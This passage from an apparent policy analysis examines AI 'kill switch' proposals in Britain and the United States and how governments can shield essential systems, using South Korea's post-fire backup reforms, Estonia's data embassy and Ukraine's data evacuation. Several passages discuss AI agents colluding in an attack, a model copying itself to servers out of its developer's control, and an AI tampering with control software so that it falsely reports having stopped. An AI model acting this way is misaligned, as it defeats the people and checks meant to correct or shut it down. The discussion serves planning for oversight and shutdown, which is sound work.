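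The British government rejected the idea in September. A spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking access to models in Britain would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*, 2026). This is a good objection to relying on a British switch to stop a model that runs in Virginia, but a weaker one to NC12, which is about data centres in Britain. If an AI in a London data centre were attacking the electricity grid, closing that data centre might well stop the attack, even if copies of the model existed abroad.

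Officials also said that any new measures would have to be proportionate. This could cover worries about collateral damage, but the published statement does not mention government services. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reports a different complaint, that British firms would still rely too much on foreign technology.

In the United States the best-known critic is Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he said that the Hugging Face agents had, by most accounts, done what someone directed them to do. He thought it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion, and more likely that officials would misuse it or cause unforeseen problems. He also feared that companies would do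 only the legal minimum, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety".

The suspension of Fable 5 in June shows that an order can work when the company cooperates, as Anthropic did. But export controls were a blunt tool, and an order meant for foreigners cut off Americans as well. A law written for the purpose might have let officials aim more narrowly, for example by suspending only the pattern of use that worried them, but it would also have made overly broad orders easier to issue.

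Thierer's worry that the shutdown power could be misused also applies to a failure to use it. The homeland security secretary, who would hold the power, works for President Trump, who in September called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". A secretary who agreed with him might never use the power, whatever happened to government systems.

Hardly anyone in these debates seems to have asked what a shutdown would do to the state's own systems. The American draft comes closest, since it mentions backups and critical infrastructure. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43*, one MP warned during the Commons committee's examination of clause 43 that directions could interrupt businesses' commercial activities. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised similar concerns about the American bill's effects on companies.

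In the June debate, Collins and Onwurah discussed the government's dependence on Amazon and Microsoft, and Onwurah gave the withdrawal of Fable 5 as an example of what could go wrong. Both were worried about decisions by foreign companies and governments. Later in the debate, Sobel quoted the government's view that data centres underpin "public service delivery". That is a reason both to protect data centres from a dangerous AI and to be careful about shutting them down. None of the public arguments for NC12 seems to include an estimate of how many public services a shutdown would interrupt.

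### When a narrow measure would not be enough

Blocking an account or stopping a model requires the company to cooperate, know where the model is and be able to trust its own software. Otherwise, the state may have to use a wider measure.

A company might refuse because it thinks the order is unlawful, or because stopping would ruin it. Under the American draft it could be fined up to $20 million a day. If a company earned $500 million a year from its model, the minimum to qualify, 25 days of maximum fines would use up the whole amount. A much larger company could afford to refuse for longer. The government could also sue. The draft lets officials inspect sites to check compliance, but does not expressly let them switch anything off.

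The state's next step would depend on who owned the machines. If the developer rented them from a cloud company, officials could ask that company to power down the cluster, and ordinary government systems would keep running. If the developer owned the building, officials might have to close it. Closing it need not harm the state much if it stood on a campus built for AI. The worst case would be a large cloud company that ran its own dangerous model among its customers' servers and refused to shut it down. Officials who entered such a building without the staff's help might not know which racks to switch off, and their safest choice might be to switch off everything.

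A state may not know where the model is. If a developer has published a model's weights, anybody with enough chips can run a copy, and the developer cannot stop them. A model could also have copied itself to servers the developer does not control, or a thief could have moved a copy there. Stopping the developer's version would then leave the copy running.

Wider measures are not much help here. Suppose one copy of the AI is running in one of a cloud company's ten regions, each equally likely. Cutting off the region in the earlier example would stop 85 government systems and have only a one-in-ten chance of stopping the AI. If two copies were running in different regions, cutting off any single region would fail. Vermeer's assessment for RAND found a similar problem with shutting down the internet.

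So when the location is unknown, a state would do better to search first. The Hugging Face attack suggests that this can be slow. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days before anyone noticed, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI could look through its own records, so finding a copy running under a false name on rented servers would probably take longer. WLRN describes another proposed American law, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency write guidelines on tracking AI agents and verifying who built them. The guidelines would help most with agents whose owners followed the rules.

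Most narrow measures work through control software, which is a problem if an AI has tampered with it. An engineer stops a model by sending a command, and the software reports that the model has stopped, but after tampering that report could be false. The American draft treats interference with a shutdown as a reason to issue an order, but the order would tell the same company to use the same kind of controls. Officials would then have to check the result, which the draft lets them do remotely, using data from the company's systems, or by visiting the site. If the data might be false, only a visit would be much use.

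Engineers who could not trust the software could still switch off the power by hand. If the AI's cluster had its own power supply and they had an accurate plan of the building, they could cut off the AI and leave the pensions database running in the next hall. Without the plan, they would have to cut power to the whole building. If they suspected that the AI had also got into the control plane for the region, they might have to cut power to every building in it, then check each system before restarting it. In the invented region, that would mean shutting down 85 systems to stop an AI that ran on one cluster.

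## Can governments separate their essential systems in advance?

In the invented region, cutting off all five buildings stopped 85 of the 100 government systems because only 15 had a working copy outside the region. A state can reduce such losses by acting before an emergency, while it still has time to choose which systems to copy and where. It can run live copies in a second centre, spread its systems over several providers, keep some in state-owned or disconnected clouds, or store copies abroad. South Korea's reforms since the Daejeon fire show what most of these options cost.

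### South Korea's new rules

The Ministry of the Interior and Safety, which is responsible for the national data centres, used to grade systems mainly by how many people used them. Bae Il-kwon, a ministry official, gave the example of the blood management system, which has few users but is essential to patients. A rule from April 2026 instead bases the grade on how a failure would affect people's lives, according to ZDNet Korea's *[AI리더스] 배일권 행안부 국장 "재난에도 멈추지 않는 AI 정부"…'DR 생태계' 판 키운다*. By August the ministry had regraded all of the country's roughly 15,000 public systems.

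| Grade | What it covers | Must be running again within | Drill on the real backup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A1 | Core functions of the state | 1 hour | Every year |
| A2 | Services the public can't do without | 3 to 12 hours | Every year |
| A3 | Important administrative work | 1 to 5 days | At least every three years |
| A4 | Everything else | 3 weeks | – |

These targets are demanding. Almost half of the Daejeon systems were still down 22 days after the fire, by which time even the least important should have been back. Only 76 systems, about one in 200, are in grade A1, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems*.

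Most of the equipment needed to meet the targets isn't in place yet. In October 2026, a year after the fire, the ministry was only starting to build live backups for the first 13 systems, including resident registration, the finance ministry's budget system, the ambulance service's system and a public disaster-alert service. It expects to finish them by mid-2027, according to *국정자원 화재 1년…정부, 1만5천개 시스템 안정성 강화한다* (한, 2026). For another 121 Daejeon systems, it will first copy the data to Gongju in real time, also by mid-2027, and add the servers to run them by 2028.

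In February, people in the industry expected the copying to be finished by the end of 2026, so it has slipped by up to six months. In September, a company was only beginning to design the backup for 38 other systems, including the mobile identity card and Government24, the document portal whose loss caused so many complaints, according to 한's *오케스트로 클라우드, 38개 공공시스템 DR 설계 맡는다…대민서비스 연속성 강화* (2026).

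Hwang Gyu-cheol, who heads the ministry's AI Government Bureau, said that the "foundation for recovery" from a large failure would be in place by the end of 2027. His claim is fair if it means South Korea won't lose another 850 terabytes of officials' files. But the government can't issue documents from a copy of the data until the copy is connected to a working server, and most of the servers come later. 김, in *국정자원 대전센터 2030년 폐쇄…정부 정보시스템 재해복구체계 전면 강화*, gives 2028 for live backups of the most important Daejeon systems and 2030 for those at Gwangju and Daegu.

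An official at the agency managing the programme estimated that the whole system would cost more than 6 trillion won (about $4.4 billion), or around 1 trillion won a year, according to ZDNet Korea's *[현장] 총 6조원 규모 DR 시장 열린다…행안부, 재해복구 인프라 구축 로드맵 공개*. The auditors' widest estimate of the harm from the fire was 351.1 billion won, so the backups would have to prevent about 17 such fires to recover their cost. The backups also protect against software faults, attacks and much worse disasters than the one at Daejeon, so this comparison understates their value, but it suggests why governments put off this spending until after a disaster.

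The 2026 budget sets aside 212 billion won for live backups and 94 billion won for copying data. Parliament approved a separate 49 billion won for emergency recovery equipment and moves to private clouds, as The Asia Business Daily reported.

### What happens to the Daejeon site

The government will close the Daejeon centre by 2030, but has not decided what will replace it. ZDNet Korea's *정부, 2030년까지 전 시스템 재해복구 구축…민간 클라우드 활용* describes a February plan for two new centres in the same city for classified data, each able to take over from the other. By October officials were considering a new building or a lease. A consortium led by the telecoms company KT is drawing up the plan, which is due by March 2027, and Hwang said nobody could estimate the cost until then. The city of Daejeon wants to keep the centre, and 김 reports that its mayor and local members of parliament have discussed re-establishing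 the headquarters there.

The ministry has also tightened battery safety. It inspected all 1,459 sites where public bodies run information systems and found 56 that had not separated their lithium batteries as the new rules require. If a building has no room to separate them, the ministry will help the agency move to a private cloud.

On 1 October it ended the semi-autonomous status of the National Information Resources Service, to tie the agency more closely to ministry policy. That might prevent an emergency manual from again being stored on one official's computer, though the ministry was already responsible for the agency when that happened.

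### How far apart two live copies can be

South Korea will give its most important systems "active-active" backup, in which two centres run the same service all the time and each change to a record must reach both. If one centre burns, the other carries on with the same records.

Active-active backup only works over short distances. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so sending a change to a centre 40 kilometres away and receiving confirmation takes at least 0.4 milliseconds. At 1,000 kilometres it takes at least 10. If registering a birth involves 20 changes, one after another, the nearer centre adds 8 milliseconds and the farther one 200. One clerk wouldn't notice the difference. But if each registration had to wait for the last, the farther centre would limit the system to 300 a minute, and a system that had to handle thousands a minute couldn't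 keep up.

Hwang said live operation becomes impossible if the centres are too far apart, according to 세계일보's *국정자원 화재 1년…"내년 말까지 대규모 장애 복구기반 마련*, though "impractical for busy systems" would be more exact. Officials are working with a distance of about 40 kilometres but may adjust it for network quality.

Forty kilometres of separation is enough to protect against a fire but gives less protection in a war, as the strikes on two of Amazon's three zones in the United Arab Emirates showed. A state that wants its systems to survive the loss of a region needs a third copy much farther away. That copy can lag a few seconds behind, so the state would lose the last few records but could still restart the service. South Korea could use its centres at Gwangju and Daegu for this.

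Keeping copies in two distant centres also doesn't help if one company runs both and the state stops that company from operating. The live copies at Daejeon and Gongju are safe from this because the state owns both centres.

### Better fire protection, more shared sites

After the fire, South Korea turned to private companies for safer buildings, which may bring some government systems closer to AI. The last three Daejeon systems to be restored, which supported officials' remote working and mobile access, now run in the public-private cloud at Daegu, where KT Cloud, Samsung SDS and NHN Cloud run their services inside a state building.

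The government's need for AI chips is also drawing it towards commercial data centres. *정부, 민간 AIDC서 GPU서비스 직접 조달…공공 클라우드 개방 가속* (최, 2026) cites industry sources who say that the Daegu centre will use AI chips at a Samsung SDS data centre in Dongtan, near Seoul. The ministry had considered putting more chips in Daegu, but the chips, power and cooling cost too much and some of the machines would have stood idle. Instead, Samsung SDS would set up a sealed zone in its Dongtan data centre and connect it to the government network by a private line. The intelligence service still had to approve the arrangement in September.

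This design separates the AI tools from the records quite well. If the state closed the Dongtan building, officials would lose the tools, but the records would stay in Daegu.

Moving the records themselves is riskier. The first 50 systems will go to private clouds by March 2027, and the state will pay for the move and the cloud fees until the end of 2027. According to 서울신문's *또 먹통될라…행정·공공 전산망 50개, 민간 클라우드로 옮긴다* (2026), these are mostly agency websites and simple information pages, so losing them for a few weeks would be a nuisance. But Bae said the budget, postal and disaster-alert systems would also move to private clouds, and these are among the 13 systems the ministry considers urgent enough to back up first.

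ZDNet Korea's *3000억 DR 시장 열린다"…정부, KT·삼성SDS·NHN '3축' 앞세워 개편 나서나* reported that the industry expected KT Cloud, Samsung SDS and NHN Cloud to take one each of three priority systems, though the government had not confirmed this. Samsung SDS also leads the consortium for the national AI computing centre, which will have 15,000 advanced AI chips by 2028, and KT is a member. Before the centre opens, customers will get some AI computing from a Samsung SDS data centre in 2027, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 국가 AI 컴퓨팅센터 첫 삽…2028년 GPU 1만5000장 구축*. Nothing public suggests that the budget system will share a building with those chips, but the same company may soon run both. That would matter only if the state had to stop all of that company's operations.

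South Korea could reduce this risk by changing how it decides where to host each system. Besides the four grades for importance, it sorts data into classified, sensitive and open. Under the February plan, the state keeps classified data in its own centres and makes heavy use of private clouds for the rest. This protects secrets, but a disaster-alert service holds few, so it can go to a commercial site even if it is one of the country's most important systems. To guard against a shutdown, a state would also have to consider where AI is hosted and how long the public could do without each service.

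### Several providers

Bae said the government must think carefully about where to put the backup if the main system is in a private cloud, and that officials were considering designs that use several clouds. The February plan copies such systems to a different region or availability zone. That would be enough to survive a fire, but only a copy outside the company would survive an order that stopped the company from operating.

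Suppose the pensions agency needs ten machines to handle its work. If it runs the system live with two providers and wants either to be able to handle the work alone, it needs ten machines with each, or 20 in total. With three providers, any two of which can handle the work together, it needs five with each, or 15 in total. The third provider saves five machines, but the agency's engineers have to know three clouds, and GAO has found that people who know two are scarce. The engineers also have to avoid each company's own database and storage tools, which are often the reason for choosing that company.

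Signing contracts with several cloud companies is much cheaper than running a system across several companies' clouds, but an agency can't use those contracts, or orders like the US Navy's four, to get its data out of a cloud that has stopped.

Other providers might also lack the capacity to take on Amazon's customers. Amazon has a three-quarter share of British public cloud contracts, so if ministers stopped the company operating anywhere in Britain, its rivals would face a rush of public customers worth about three times as much as the ones they already had, along with banks and shops. An agency already running its systems with a second provider would keep its machines there, but one that had only signed a contract might find none available.

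South Korea's new rule also requires a service agreement with any company that hosts a government system, to guarantee a minimum level of stability. The agreement gives the company a reason to look after its batteries, but it would be of little use if the state itself had told the company to stop operating.

### The case for national control

Mark Boost, the chief executive of the British cloud provider Civo, argues that Britain should depend less on foreign companies. He welcomed the shutdown power that peers proposed in September, but told Kelly that it "only solves half the problem". He said Britain's reliance on foreign suppliers already gives other governments and overseas companies a kill switch over its infrastructure and defence systems. He wants public buyers to put British-built technology first.

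Boost would profit from this policy, since Civo sells what he wants the government to buy. Kelly also quotes a survey in which 74% of respondents worried about someone cutting off their access to services. Proton, which ran the survey, sells email and storage as an alternative to the American companies. The worry is still reasonable, because when the American government acted against Claude Fable 5 in June, customers in every country lost the model and Britain had no say in the decision.

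National control would also make it easier to target a shutdown at particular racks. A British minister can send officials into a British company's building and require the company to keep a plan of which racks run what, but can't do either at a data centre in Virginia.

However, it would not separate government systems from AI. Boost wants British technology to power "an independent AI future", so a successful national provider would probably run AI models and ministries' records on the same sites, as Amazon does. Its customers would then have the same problem as Amazon's. Boost's claim that ending reliance on foreign companies is the best way to remove existential security risks doesn't follow, because a dangerous AI would be just as dangerous in a British-owned data centre.

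A system is protected from a shutdown of AI sites if it runs in a building with no AI in it. States already own some buildings like this. South Korea's experience shows the disadvantages, including cost. Officials there found it cheaper to rent AI chips than to install them at Daegu, because a large company can use its machines for other customers when the government doesn't need them. A smaller country or provider has fewer customers to spread the cost over.

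Security is the other objection. Jeong Jae-woong, who led the task force on South Korea's reforms, said that the state's data centres had lower safety standards than private ones, citing the unseparated batteries. The worst failure of a government's data centre in recent years happened in a building that the state owned, guarded and closed to fire inspectors. Drones destroyed customers' data in Amazon's Bahrain region, but that happened during a war.

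Disconnected clouds are a compromise in which a large company builds the system but the government keeps it on its own premises. Nobody has published how long one could run without the supplier's repairs and updates, so a government considering one should ask the supplier before signing a contract.

### Copies abroad

Estonia has gone furthest in planning to run a state from abroad. The Soviet Union occupied the country for decades, and in 2007 cyberattacks disrupted its government websites and banks. In 2017 Estonia agreed with Luxembourg to open a "data embassy", a set of Estonian servers in a data centre owned by the Luxembourg government. The servers hold copies of essential registers, including those of the population, land ownership and companies. The agreement protects the premises like an embassy, so Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's consent.

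Estonia keeps copies of its citizenship and property records on its own servers in Luxembourg. If every data centre in Estonia shut down, the state would still have those records, and its engineers could run services from Luxembourg, although people in Estonia would need a working connection to use them. The arrangement suits a shutdown of AI sites because the copies are outside Estonia and don't depend on a commercial cloud. Estonia does depend on Luxembourg, though. The agreement between the two countries keeps Luxembourg's officials out of the server room, but a power cut or fire in the building could still affect Estonia's servers.

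Such an agreement takes years and works best for a small state with modest amounts of data and a friendly host. Larger and more secretive governments may refuse. China makes remote backup centres nearly compulsory for its most important systems but tightly restricts backups outside the country, according to ZDNet Korea's *국정자원 화재가 키운 공공 DR…미·중은 '기준'부터 세웠다*. The United Arab Emirates' health data law created a similar obstacle for clinics there.

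Ukraine had no data embassy and had to move its records in a hurry. Its law kept government data out of public clouds until parliament changed it in February 2022, about a week before Russia invaded. Microsoft later reported that a cruise missile had hit a government data centre early in the invasion. Amazon sent in suitcase-sized storage devices, which Ukrainian staff filled with data and sent back for Amazon to load into its cloud. Amazon eventually put the total at more than 10 petabytes, including data from universities and companies as well as ministries. Microsoft moved other systems to its data centres elsewhere in Europe.

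Carrying data out in suitcases was faster than sending it over cables. Transferring 10 petabytes over a line of 10 gigabits a second would take about 93 days without a pause. The 850 terabytes that South Korea lost in G-Drive would have taken about eight days at that speed, so a complete outside copy was possible.

Ukraine's example is encouraging, but a government planning to shut down a cloud could not simply repeat it. The Ukrainians had months of warning that Russia was massing troops, and the cloud companies helped willingly and largely at their own expense. If the danger came from an AI running on Amazon's machines, Amazon's cloud would be the wrong place to send a copy of the government's data. Ukraine also moved its data first, and a ministry that did the same would still need engineers to rebuild the services that use it.

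### Four arrangements against three events

The table tests each arrangement on its own. A real government would combine them.

| Arrangement | A fire in one building | The loss of a region | An order that stops one provider everywhere | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live copy in a second centre about 40 km away | Service continues | May lose both copies | Service continues only if the provider doesn't run both centres | Two full sets of equipment and regular drills |
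| System running live with two providers | Service continues | Service continues if the providers use different regions | Service continues | Up to twice the machines, and staff who know both clouds |
| One state-owned or disconnected cloud | Service stops, as at Daejeon | Service stops if the cloud is in that region | Service continues until it needs the supplier | Machines that stand idle, and safety that the state must pay for itself |
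| Copy of the data abroad | Data survives, service returns later | Data survives, service returns later | Data survives unless the provider holds the copy | A treaty or a change in the law, and reliance on the host |

A system will stay up through all three events only if it runs live with two providers in different regions. This is the hardest arrangement to build, so few agencies will use it for more than a handful of systems. It would be cheaper to run the main system in a commercial cloud and keep a copy in a state-owned centre some distance away. The commercial cloud protects better against fire, and the state's centre would survive an order against the company.

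South Korea has nearly everything it needs for this, but it has not said that it will use Gongju to back up the systems it moves to private clouds, and engineers would have to build those systems to run in both places. The extra work would probably be worth it for the 76 systems in grade A1, but it would be a waste of money for an agency's website.

The yearly drills could show whether any of this works. In a drill for A1 and A2 systems, staff must move the live service to the backup, which simulates losing a data centre. They could simulate losing a provider by blocking every connection to it for an afternoon and seeing what else stops. Officials at Daejeon learned which systems depended on the burned floor only when they tried to restart the others.
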